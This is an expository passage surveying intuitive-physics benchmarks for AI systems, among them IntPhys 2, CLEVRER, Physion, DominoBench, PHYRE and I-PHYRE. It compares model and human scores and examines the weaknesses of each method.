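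IntPhys 2 also keeps the sets of four videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle. The ball can roll straight on only if the path is clear, and it can change course as though it had hit something only if the path is blocked. A system therefore can't succeed just by learning that one of the two movements is odd.

| Accuracy (%) | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
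|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Cosmos (generates video) | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | 96.4 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run, which inflates the model scores. The human score is a majority vote of three people. On another 344 clips, whose answers Meta keeps private for its *Physical Reasoning from Video* leaderboard, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people scored 92.4%.

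Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory explains the drop in scores from IntPhys to IntPhys 2. Objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, while V-JEPA handles three or four seconds of video at a time. If the last frame that shows a ball is no longer in view when the screen hiding it drops, the model has no basis for expecting a ball. Realistic scenery doesn't explain the drop, since V-JEPA scored 52% on the easy clips, which have simple surroundings and brightly coloured shapes. Moving cameras don't explain it either, since V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did slightly worse when the camera was still.

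Memory can't fully explain how text models perform, since they can take in an entire clip. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked four newer open models directly whether IntPhys 2 events were possible. The models scored between 48% and 50%, and one called nearly every event plausible. When the researchers added descriptions of the clip and relevant physics rules to the prompt, the best model reached 54%. These open models are weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the results don't show what the best systems can do.

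### Would a child's view of the world help?

The models may score poorly because online videos are the wrong material to learn from. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same comparison, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. A pixel-predicting model trained on SAYCam scored 53%.

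Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They suspect that children also learn physics by moving and acting, an idea related to the embodiment hypothesis.

The experiment is weak evidence about children's video in particular, because all four models scored near chance on IntPhys 2, and such scores could hardly have shown that one kind of video was better than another. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials did well on the easier IntPhys, so a comparison on that test might have shown a difference between the models. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their dataset is far smaller than what a child sees and contains no record of the child's movements.

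The results for individual clips are more worrying for the method. The surprise scores for a possible clip and the matching impossible clip rose and fell almost together, so a small amount of noise could determine which clip had the higher average score.

### Physics or familiar motion?

A ball that vanishes and reappears elsewhere breaks a law of physics, but it also produces a jump between frames that natural video hardly ever contains. A network that had learned only how patches of an image usually move would therefore also give it a high surprise score. Rivera raised a similar objection to the drawbridge experiment.

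In the conference poster *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They flipped clips from GRASP and IntPhys left to right or upside down, or played them backwards. None of these changes affects how smoothly or how much things move. A possible event is still possible when flipped left to right, but a dropped ball falls upwards in an upside-down clip, and a ball that slows to a stop speeds up from rest when the clip runs backwards.

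On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and backwards clips but not for mirrored ones, as it should for a model that has learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, it rose only for mirrored clips. IntPhys doesn't test gravity, and many rolling movements look fine in reverse, which may help explain why surprise didn't rise for upside-down and backwards clips. No physical principle could explain the increase for mirrored clips, however. The poster's abstract gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

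Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each case the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. It should stop on the platform and fall through the hole, so two of the four combinations were physically impossible. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both settings, which means this measure of surprise followed the kind of movement rather than whether the movement was possible.

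Hristov and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on events over a hole and on a platform. When they used a single cut-off for calling an event impossible, the model was right 81% of the time over the hole and 27% of the time on the platform, an average of 54%. Testing only the hole would have made it seem to understand support. It wrongly flagged about 69% of physically possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which a ball landed properly on the platform.

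They also found that factors other than physics affect V-JEPA 2's error. Replacing a clip with a single repeated frame from it usually raised the error, even though nothing happens in a still image. Shifting the colours of the whole clip lowered it.

### What V-JEPA's defenders can say

One can fairly argue that IntPhys 2 mainly tests how long a model can remember a hidden object, so failing it doesn't undermine V-JEPA's success with short clips. This argument doesn't apply to the ball and the platform, because the ball falls in plain view.

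A stronger reply is that surprise scores are a poor measure of what a network has learned. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) left several video models unchanged and trained a small extra network to tell possible from impossible clips using the models' internal representations. They scored IntPhys 2 strictly, counting a set of four clips as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones. Random scores would get one set in six right. With the most capable extra network, V-JEPA got 65% and V-JEPA 2 got 66%. So V-JEPA's representations hold information about whether events are possible, even though its surprise scores on the same benchmark are close to useless.

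That supports V-JEPA but weakens the case for the theory behind it, because the highest score, 74%, went to VideoMAE. VideoMAE predicts pixels, an approach Garrido and colleagues had found inferior. The results also vary with the extra network. When Hristov and colleagues used a simpler one, V-JEPA 2 was right on 58% of single IntPhys 2 clips and a later VideoMAE on 49%. Researchers in both studies trained the extra network on labelled examples of impossible events, which the models themselves never had.

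V-JEPA's representations also seem unusually sensitive to the order of events. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared models' representations of a clip with their representations of the same clip played backwards, on a scale where 1 means identical. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 both scored about 0.37, VideoMAEv2 scored 0.57 and VideoPrism scored 0.85. This is evidence against the idea that V-JEPA detects only how much things move. But a network can distinguish forwards from backwards by learning the order in which people usually do things, such as opening a jar before scooping something out of it.

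### Surprise without use

When a study rules out other explanations, a higher surprise score for the impossible clip shows that the event contradicted one of the model's predictions. It doesn't show which rule, if any, the model relied on, or whether the model could use that rule for anything else. When Riochet and colleagues introduced IntPhys, they wrote that a system might do superbly on it and still fail to connect what it knows with language, so they recommended using it alongside other tests. Physion, for instance, measures how well a model predicts what will happen next.

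Video generators can contain information about what is physically possible without reliably using it in the videos they make. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three generators. For one of them, WAN, the classifiers judged single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel with 81% accuracy on average, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. Yet generators produce videos that break physical laws, as Physics-IQ found by comparing their output with real footage.

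V-JEPA had even less opportunity to use what it learned. Garrido and colleagues note that it predicts only as an observer and can't take into account an action that someone is about to perform. It could therefore give a high surprise score to a film of a cup sinking through a table without being able to work out where to put a cup down. Later models take actions as input, and Hristov and colleagues found that three of them had higher prediction error when given the wrong action. This is a step towards using what a model has learned, though predicting what a given push will do is easier than finding a push that achieves a goal.

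## Predicting and explaining simulated events

Researchers can test a model by stopping a video early, or showing a single picture, and asking it to predict what happens next, rather than by measuring its surprise.

### One collision, four questions

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses a physics engine to simulate CLEVR's solids moving and colliding on a flat tabletop for seven seconds. The system being tested receives the first five seconds of video, and the last two are used to determine the answers to questions about what happens next. To make collisions likely, the video generator starts with one moving object and adds others on course to hit it or each other. The benchmark has 20,000 videos and about 305,000 questions, and each question has a functional program.

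Suppose a grey sphere rolls in and hits a blue cube. The cube slides into a yellow cylinder, and a purple cylinder then slides across the spot where the cube had been. The video ends with the yellow cylinder heading for a red cube. CLEVRER's four types of question would cover this scene as follows:

- Descriptive: what colour is the first object the sphere hits? Blue.
- Explanatory: what is responsible for the blue cube hitting the yellow cylinder? The sphere is, and so is its collision with the cube. The purple cylinder is not.
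- Predictive: what will happen next? The yellow cylinder will hit the red cube.
- Counterfactual: what would happen without the sphere? The blue cube would stay put and never reach the yellow cylinder, but the purple cylinder would run into it.

The counterfactual answer includes a collision that never occurs in the video, so a system can't find it by watching more carefully. Explanatory questions require less physics than they seem to. Yi and colleagues count one event as a cause of another if it comes right before it on the same object, and they count earlier events in the chain as responsible too. A system can apply that rule by listing the collisions in order, without working out how hard anything hit. If the sphere had only grazed a cube that was already sliding towards the cylinder, the sphere would still count as responsible.

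Descriptive questions have one-word answers. The others come with two to four options, and a system gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly.

| Questions answered correctly (%) | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| Network that reads only the question | 34.7 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 3.1 |
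| MAC, adapted to video | 85.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| TVQA+ | 72.0 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 4.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

MAC, which had scored 98.9% on CLEVR, described the videos well but did little better than random guessing on the explanatory and counterfactual questions, and worse than random on the predictive ones. TVQA+, a video question-answering system that received features for each object, got almost half the predictive questions right.

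NS-DR is Yi and colleagues' own neuro-symbolic system. One network lists the objects in each frame, another predicts how they will move and collide, and an ordinary program uses the results to answer the question. It did far better than the other models on questions about causes, but the researchers had trained it on labelled objects and 1,000 question programs, and had written the operations that trace causes. It scored lowest on counterfactual questions, which require it to simulate the longest stretches of unseen motion.

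### Will the two objects touch?

CLEVRER's physics is limited to collisions on a flat surface. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has eight kinds of scene: rows of dominoes, stacks that may topple, collisions, containers, falling and bouncing objects, attached objects, rolling or sliding objects, and draping cloth. The question is always whether a red object will touch a yellow one before everything comes to rest. Contact is a proxy for the physical event of interest, such as a tower falling onto a mat or a bowl holding a ball.

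Viewers see the first 1.5 seconds of each clip. Each kind of scene has 150 test clips, and the objects touch in half of them, so chance accuracy is 50%. Bear and colleagues recruited 100 people for each kind of scene and gave them ten practice clips. People got 71% right on average and did better on rolling objects than on attached objects or cloth.

Some models saw the video, as people did. Others, called particle models, received the simulator's record of where every part of every object was and learned to predict how the parts would move. Particle models matched people on many kinds of scene, and one, DPI, matched human accuracy overall. None of the models that saw only pixels came close. Bear and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was extracting a physical description of the scene from the images.

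The particle models had an advantage over people too, because they received exact positions and the shapes of surfaces that no camera could capture. Their success shows that a network can learn the dynamics when given the layout, but not that the pixel models would have predicted well with better perception.

Bear and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from each model's internal representations whether two objects would touch. Adding the model's own predictions of the future didn't improve the answers, so whatever the pixel models got right came from cues in the opening seconds. Showing the whole clip, including any contact, raised accuracy by about nine points, so the models could sometimes recognise a contact that they had failed to predict.

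### As accurate as people, but on different clips

By 2026, a pixel model had nearly matched people's accuracy on Physion. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) left V-JEPA 2 unchanged and trained a small network to answer Physion's questions from its representations. Over eight training runs from different random starting points, the average score was 73.2%, compared with the 74.2% the researchers calculated for people from the human data.

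They then compared the answers clip by clip. The majority answer of the eight runs differed from the human majority on 26.4% of clips, while the majorities of two random halves of the human volunteers differed on only 4.8%. Two systems that are each right 73% of the time would disagree on about 39% of yes-or-no questions if their mistakes were unrelated, and on none if they made the same mistakes. V-JEPA 2's mistakes were therefore only loosely related to people's. Individual people agree less than the 4.8% suggests, because a majority vote hides individual mistakes.

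V-JEPA 2 scored higher than people on attached objects (75.6% to 63.8%) but lower on dominoes (58.2% to 68.7%). It also scored about 12 points lower on rolling and sliding, though Li and colleagues warn that some of those clips are sensitive to how the scene is rendered.

On the clips that people found hardest, they were right only 30.7% of the time, well below chance. Bear and colleagues had noticed such clips, many of which show an object that could easily tip either way or end in an unlikely outcome. People get these clips wrong because they predict the likely outcome. V-JEPA 2 got 50.4% of the hardest clips right, so it didn't make the same errors as consistently as people did, but it did no better than chance.

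Comparing a system's errors with people's can help show how it makes predictions in a way that accuracy alone cannot. The system might work out how a scene will unfold, or it might have learned that scenes with a certain layout usually end in contact. These two methods can earn the same score but should fail on different clips. Some psychologists think people run a rough mental simulation, and a system that did the same should be fooled by the same near-misses.

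Li and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that V-JEPA 2 relies more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating forward. They accept that V-JEPA 2 might hold simulation-like information that their small added network failed to use. Agreement wouldn't have shown that V-JEPA 2 simulates either, since two systems that use the same crude rule of thumb also make the same mistakes. Agreement also isn't always desirable, because a robot carrying glasses should predict a fluke if it can.

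All the objects in Physion have the same density and bounciness, so a viewer can make predictions from appearance. In *Physion++*, Tung, Ding and colleagues (2023) varied mass, friction, elasticity and deformability, none of which a viewer can read from a still frame. For example, a falling domino may topple a light domino but not a heavy one. Each video therefore first shows the objects interacting so that a viewer can infer the hidden property. Where necessary, a curtain then covers the scene while the program resets the objects. The videos come in pairs whose prediction phases start with the same frame but end differently. Tung and colleagues found that no model reliably used the hidden properties and that all did much worse than people.

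### Does seeing fail, or reasoning?

A wrong prediction can come from misreading the scene or from reasoning badly about it. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, tried to separate these two causes in six VLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They asked a main question and five smaller ones about each of 2,110 videos from Physion and Physion++. Three of the smaller questions tested perception, such as whether the model could identify the moving object and its goal. The other two tested physics by asking where the object would go and how the objects were arranged relative to each other.

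A model that answers by seeing the scene and reasoning about it should do much better on videos where it passes the smaller questions about perception and physics. GPT-4o was right on 56.0% of the videos where it passed all the perception questions and 54.4% of those where it failed at least one. The largest difference was for o1 on the physics questions, 60.1% against 48.6%. Most models did better on the perception questions than on the physics ones.

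Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often give the right answer for the wrong reasons. But the six models scored between about 37% and 56% on the main question, where chance is 50%, so most of their correct answers could also have been lucky guesses, which their answers to the smaller questions wouldn't predict. The study is good evidence that the scores don't reflect physical understanding, but it doesn't show clearly which ability failed. A better way to find out is to supply one ability at a time and see whether the answers improve.

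### Supplying the missing step

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) did this with much stronger models. Each picture is a side view of a contraption drawn on a grid. A person pushes a ball, which sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms such as ledges, pits, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. Other people stand or lie in the way, and the model has to say who dies.

The 854 pictures form 427 pairs. The two pictures in a pair differ slightly in one measurement, and that difference changes what happens to one person. In one pair, a small ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw with spikes above a person. If the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the seesaw tips and the spikes hit the person. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures scores exactly 50% on the people whose outcomes differ and gets no pairs fully right.

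Ferrara tested 30 models, 16 of them on the full set. The best, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, were right about the deciding person 75% of the time and got both pictures fully right in about 40% of pairs. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5, scored 57–61% and 15–16% on the same two measures. They were right about the other people 85–90% of the time, so their accounts could look competent even when they missed the deciding detail. They gave identical answers for both pictures in at least half of the pairs. On a subset of 124 pictures, three Gemini 4 models were right about the deciding person 62–71% of the time.

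Ferrara then gave three of the Claude models different kinds of help on the smaller set:

| Accuracy on the deciding person (%) | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 59 | 58 | 57 |
| Exact coordinates instead of the picture | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| Picture, with the deciding step pointed out | 65 | 73 | 59 |
| Picture, with the deciding calculation written out | 91 | 86 | 82 |

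Misreading the picture therefore explains little of the failure. By contrast, in Dan's test with CLEVR-like scenes, models given coordinates answered almost perfectly, because the questions were about where things are, which follows directly from the coordinates. In a chain reaction, the coordinates give only the starting positions. Physion's particle models could use them because they had trained on simulated motion, whereas a VLM has to work out the motion in text.

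However, the written-out calculation also includes quantities that a still image can't show, such as a ball's speed after several mechanisms, so the experiment can't separate a model's ability to choose the right calculation from its ability to work out the inputs. The GPT-6 models, which did best unaided, gained only five or six points from the calculation on the full set.

DominoBench is also a poor guide to everyday physical sense. Every pair sits close to a tipping point by design, and Ferrara didn't test people, who might well misjudge a counterweight that is a quarter of a square too wide. The Claude models ran without tools, so they couldn't write and run a simulation, as an engineer might in a case this close. The four models' overconfidence is more worrying for practical use. They gave the deciding person a chance of death of at least 80% or at most 20% in 63–76% of pictures, but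 were right in only 59–63% of those cases.

### Billiards from a single picture

*BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction in a simpler world. Each problem shows a billiard table with seven numbered balls and an arrow showing the white ball's direction and speed. The prompt gives the friction and specifies that collisions lose no energy. The model must predict which balls and walls the white ball will hit, and where every ball will be after one to five seconds.

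GPT-5.5 had the best combined score, 73.6%. It named the walls correctly 90% of the time. Its predicted positions were within one ball's radius of the correct position 87% of the time after one second and more than 60% of the time after five. Small errors in direction grow with each bounce, so scores generally fell as the prediction period got longer.

Extra reasoning greatly improved predictions of which balls the white ball would hit. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%, while GPT-5.4-Pro, a version set to reason for longer, scored 78.0% and used about eight times as many tokens. This fits DominoBench's finding that models can often carry out calculations they don't attempt by default.

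Wang and colleagues report that when the outcome is hard to work out, models tend to predict that nothing will collide, an error they call stasis bias. They use it to explain why Claude Opus 4.7 predicted final positions well but scored only 20% on predicting which balls would collide. The explanation is plausible for the positions, because roughly half the scenes contain no collision, so most balls never move and a model could place them correctly by copying their starting positions. It fits the collision score less well, because a model that always answered "no collision" would be fully correct in about half the scenes, much better than 20% unless the scoring gives most weight to collisions that do happen. Wang and colleagues give neither a chance level nor human scores, so it is hard to tell how much of any score could come from predicting that nothing happens.

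### Choosing and ordering frames

*ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) poses a similar problem with real footage. A model watches the start of an event, such as a drop falling into water, and picks the next frame from three or six candidates. In a second task, it puts three or four later frames in order. Each task has about 400 items.

| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | InternVL-3.5 38B (open) |
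|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame, 3 options | 33.3 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 29.5 |
| Next frame, 6 options | 16.7 | 70.5 | 63.0 | 17.0 |
| Order 3 frames | 16.7 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 28.0 |
| Order 4 frames | 4.2 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 5.5 |

The leading commercial models score well above chance, while many open models score close to it. Zhu and colleagues describe the drop in scores from three frames to four as a collapse, but chance is also lower with four frames, which have 24 possible orders rather than six. GPT-5.5 scores about four times the chance level with three frames and ten times with four. Without human scores, we can't judge how good a score of 40% is.

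The same project shows why Zhu and colleagues used pictures as answers. They also wrote ordinary questions about the videos, and GPT-5.4 answered 98.2% correctly with the video and 95.0% without it. When they changed the wording to contradict what the video showed, the accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 93.6% to 48.6%, while GPT-5.4 still scored 93.7%.

In the frame tasks, models often sorted frames by a simple visual trend, such as how far things had moved, instead of by the order of events. They also tended to choose frames from too late in the sequence. Shown a hairdryer pointed at a piece of paper, one model chose a frame in which the paper had already blown far away, when the correct frame showed it starting to flutter. That error is hard to classify as a failure of physical understanding, because the paper does blow away and the model's mistake was about how soon.

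## Solving simulated physics puzzles: PHYRE

PHYRE tests the ability to bring about a physical event, which is a different skill from predicting one. Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research borrowed CLEVR's idea of keeping scenes plain so that the reasoning is the hard part. Each puzzle is a flat, box-shaped world seen from the side, containing balls, bars, upright sticks and jars. Black bodies never move. The others fall, collide and slide with a little friction. The goal is always to make a green body touch a particular blue or purple body for at least three seconds.

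The player makes one move, adding a red ball of a chosen size anywhere there is room, and then watches the simulator run without being able to intervene. If the move fails, the scene resets and the player can try again. The outcome can be sensitive to the ball's size and position. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a small red ball fails to knock a green ball off its platform and a larger one succeeds, but the larger one fails if it starts slightly further left.

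The player sees an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Colours mark which bodies can move and which two must touch, so the player needs no language to understand the goal. The player doesn't receive the bodies' masses or speeds.

### Templates and tiers

Bakhtin and colleagues made two sets of puzzles, which they call tiers. The player adds one red ball in the one-ball tier and two in the two-ball tier. Each tier has 25 templates with 100 puzzles each. Puzzles from the same template share a design and a goal, but the bodies differ in position, size and angle, so a move that solves one puzzle usually won't solve all the others.

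Within-template testing uses new puzzles from templates the system has trained on. Cross-template testing uses kinds of puzzle it has never seen. Typically, the system trains on 20 templates and is tested on the other five. Cross-template testing is closer to the problem that the primates mentioned earlier failed to solve.

The two-ball tier is harder because a move takes six numbers (a position and a radius for each ball) instead of three. Bakhtin and colleagues call the one-ball tier harder in one sentence, but this is evidently a mistake, since all their measurements show the reverse. They designed the puzzles so that a player making random moves needs on average no more than 10,000 attempts in the one-ball tier and 100,000 in the two-ball tier.

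A program tried random moves on each puzzle to confirm that it could be solved. A move counted as a solution only if it still worked when shifted half a pixel in each of eight directions. A one-ball puzzle passed if more than about one valid move in 100,000 met this standard.

### How the scoring works

PHYRE rewards solving puzzles in few attempts. Let *s*ₖ be the percentage of test puzzles a system has solved by its *k*th attempt, for *k* from 1 to 100. The score, AUCCESS, is a weighted average of these percentages:

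AUCCESS = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*s*₁₀₀) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀), where *w*ₖ = ln(*k* + 1) − ln(*k*)

The first weight is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the hundredth is about 0.01. Nearly all the terms cancel in the sum, so the weights total ln 101, or about 4.615.

If a system solves every puzzle on exactly its second attempt, *s*₁ is 0 and all the later percentages are 100. The system loses only the first weight, so it scores 100 × (4.615 − 0.693) ÷ 4.615, or about 85. In general, a system that solves every puzzle on attempt *n* scores 100 × (1 − ln *n* ÷ ln 101).

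| Every puzzle solved at attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUCCESS | 100 | 85 | 76 | 65 | 50 | 26 | 0.2 |

A system that solves half the puzzles at the first attempt and never solves the rest can also score 50, the same as one that always needs ten attempts. To distinguish the two, Bakhtin and colleagues also report the percentage of puzzles solved within ten attempts.

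### The first results

The strongest baseline was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how good an action is in a given situation. It was trained on the results of 100,000 random moves per puzzle to predict, from a picture of the puzzle and a move, whether the move would work. In the test, it rated 10,000 candidate moves on each new puzzle and tried them in order, starting with the highest rated.

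| AUCCESS | One ball, within templates | One ball, across templates | Two balls, within templates | Two balls, across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Deep Q-network | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| Deep Q-network that keeps learning during the test | 77.6 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 39.6 |

Within ten attempts, the ordinary network solved 81% of one-ball puzzles from familiar templates and 35% from new ones. The new templates weren't harder in themselves, because random moves did about equally well in both settings. The laws of motion were also the same, so a network that had learned how bodies fall and collide should have done nearly as well on new templates. This network's score fell by more than half, so it had mostly learned which placements work in the templates it was trained on.

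Some of the 36.8 didn't depend on the picture either. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested a player that tried the same moves in the same order on every new puzzle, starting with those that had solved the most training puzzles. This blind baseline scored 18.5. The deep Q-network's cross-template score also varied with the choice of held-out templates, ranging from 19 to 46 over ten splits.

Learning during the test raised the cross-template score to 56.2, but this isn't quite the ability that cross-template testing is meant to measure. The five new templates supply 500 puzzles, and the network updated itself after each one, so it had already practised on similar puzzles before it reached many of the later ones. It also learned from up to 100 attempts at every puzzle, even when the score counted only the first few. The result does show that the network could learn new kinds of puzzle with practice.

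### Does predicting the motion help?

None of these baselines predicted what a ball would do after landing. Bakhtin and colleagues suggested adding a forward-prediction model, a network that learns to imitate the simulator, so that a system could predict the outcome of a move before trying it. Girdhar and colleagues built several such models. For each candidate move, one network predicted the next ten seconds and another classified whether the predicted scene solved the puzzle.

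Their best system scored 80.0 within templates and 40.3 across them. The same system without the prediction step scored 76.7 and 40.7, so prediction helped a little with familiar designs and not at all with new ones. It helped most on puzzles with many objects. The models that predicted motion most accurately did not solve the most puzzles. A small error near a collision can change whether a puzzle is solved while barely changing the predicted picture.

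Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, questioned whether prediction was useful at all. They trained an ordinary image classifier to look at a puzzle with the red ball already in place and say whether it would work. The classifier scored 84.2 within templates and 56.3 across them without predicting any motion. They then gave a video classifier different amounts of help:

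| AUCCESS of the video classifier | Within templates | Across templates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting picture only | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| Starting picture and three predicted frames | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| Four true frames from the simulator | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| Eight true frames from the simulator | about 95 | about 95 |

With eight true frames, one per second, the gap between familiar and new templates disappeared. Recognising that a move has worked therefore carries over easily to new templates, and the hard part is predicting whether it will. The predicted frames barely helped, which Li and colleagues attributed to errors that build up over time.

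Their 56.3 is hard to compare with older results. They list Girdhar and colleagues' best system at 52.6 across templates, while Girdhar and colleagues report 40.3. They list another system, RPIN, at 50.9, while the survey by Melnik and colleagues lists it at 42. Cross-template scores depend heavily on which templates are held out, so a different choice might explain these gaps. The classifier's lead is probably smaller than a comparison with the older papers' scores suggests.

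In Melnik and colleagues' survey, the best one-ball scores up to late 2023 were 86 within templates and 56 across them. Only one of the later groups had tried the two-ball tier, where the best scores were 77 within templates and 24 across them. The score of 24 is barely above the deep Q-network's 23.2 from 2019.

The training puzzles may be part of the problem. *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (2025) reports that PHYRE is hard for a model of object motion especially because its scenes cover a limited range of interactions. Twenty templates may not contain enough kinds of collision to teach general mechanics. More interactive training would not necessarily help. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) found that vision-language models trained by building block towers also failed to carry the skill to new tasks.

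### People and the Virtual Tools game

PHYRE was published without human scores, but they exist for a very similar game called Virtual Tools. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) built it at the same time as PHYRE and described it in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*. The player chooses one of three oddly shaped objects and places it in a two-dimensional scene to get a red object into a green area. As in PHYRE, the player acts once, watches the result, and can try again after failing. The 30 levels require different strategies, such as launching a ball, blocking it or propping up a seesaw.

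Allen and colleagues asked 94 people to play 14 levels each, with the option to give up on a level after two minutes. On average, people solved 81% of levels and took 4.5 attempts. More than two thirds failed the hardest level, and everyone solved the easiest. Some people tried an unpromising idea, saw it fail and switched to a better one. Others had the right idea at once and spent a few attempts adjusting it. The PHYRE baselines made little use of what happened in a failed attempt, which Bakhtin and colleagues named as a main reason the baselines needed so many attempts.

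Allen and colleagues then built a model of how people might do this. It works in a loop:

1. It picks a movable object and considers placing a tool just above or below it.
2. It runs the placement four times in a physics engine, with random errors added to the collisions, and checks how much closer the red object gets to the goal.
3. If the average result is good enough, it makes the move in the real game. If it has considered five moves without finding a good one, it makes the best so far.
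4. It uses both the imagined and the real results to decide where to look next.

The model took 4.2 attempts on average, and levels that were hard for people were usually hard for the model. That makes it plausible that people solve such puzzles by running a rough simulation. The result doesn't show how anyone could learn the simulation, because the model started with a working physics engine.

### Should a player bring its own simulator?

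Bakhtin and colleagues anticipated systems that search for a solution in a built-in simulator and submit only the winning move. They consider this a violation of the spirit of the benchmark if the simulator's physics is written by hand, and an extreme case if the system calls PHYRE's own simulator. They also discourage combining learning with many hand-coded rules specific to PHYRE. They don't object to a network that learns to imitate the simulator, though they expected it to be difficult to train one to do so exactly.

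The objection is clearly right for PHYRE's own simulator. AUCCESS counts attempts, and a system with a private copy of the simulator can make unlimited uncounted attempts. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a set of fewer than 100,000 candidate moves includes a solution to every one-ball puzzle, which is a small search for a computer. The results of such a search would not show whether the system had learned any physics.

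If engineers hand-code how balls bounce, a system's score mostly reflects the engineers' understanding. The neuro-symbolic systems raised a similar question of credit on CLEVR. Allen and colleagues' model also uses hand-coded physics, but they used it to explain human behaviour and didn't present it as a machine that had learned to solve puzzles.

A general-purpose model that writes its own simulator is a harder case, which Bakhtin and colleagues had little reason to consider in 2019. No one has hand-coded anything for PHYRE, so the model has to read the shapes and positions from the picture, decide which forces matter and write a working program. That looks like using physical understanding, and an engineer might approach the puzzle the same way.

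*PhysMind* (2026) applies this approach to videos. The system rebuilds a filmed scene as a program, fits its motion to the video, and runs the program to answer questions. On CLEVRER, which shows simple tabletop scenes, it answered 72.6% of questions correctly, compared with 34.3% when the same underlying model reasoned in words, and 67.2% for GPT-5.5. It beat GPT-5.5 by 19 points on counterfactual questions but did 19 points worse on prediction. The gain from writing a simulator was smaller on Physion++, which has more varied physics. There the system scored 59.6%, compared with 51.6% for the same model reasoning in words and 58.1% for GPT-5.5.

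PHYRE's world is even tidier, so the approach might do very well there. But the simulation would have to be precise, because a slightly misplaced ball can turn a success into a failure, and Li and colleagues found that approximate predictions were almost useless. Failed attempts could help, since each one gives the model real motion to compare with its program.

The remaining worry is that the model might reproduce PHYRE's rules from memory, because the benchmark's code is public. That would be closer to running the simulator than to working out the physics. One remedy is to change the rules, as Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) did in *NovPhy* with puzzles based on the video game Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs. They applied eight kinds of change to five kinds of scene, such as rolling and falling. They made sure that players had to deal with the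 change to solve the puzzle, just as a bowler has to adjust to a lane that has become slippery. People did far better than any of the 11 systems tested, and even the systems that adapted usually took longer than people to do so.

On such a test, a model that had memorised an ordinary physics engine would start with the wrong simulator and have to use its failed attempts to correct it. If it succeeded, its use of code would be a poor reason to deny it credit.

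### Acting at the right moment: I-PHYRE

In PHYRE, a player can take as long as it likes to act, because nothing moves until it does. *I-PHYRE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes timing part of the puzzle. The player removes grey blocks, one at a time, so that all the red balls fall into a hole. In one game, a ball rests on one block and against another on its right. If the player removes the lower block first, the ball drops straight down and misses the hole. If the player removes the right-hand block first, the ball starts rolling, and the player must then remove the lower block quickly enough for the ball to fall into the hole.

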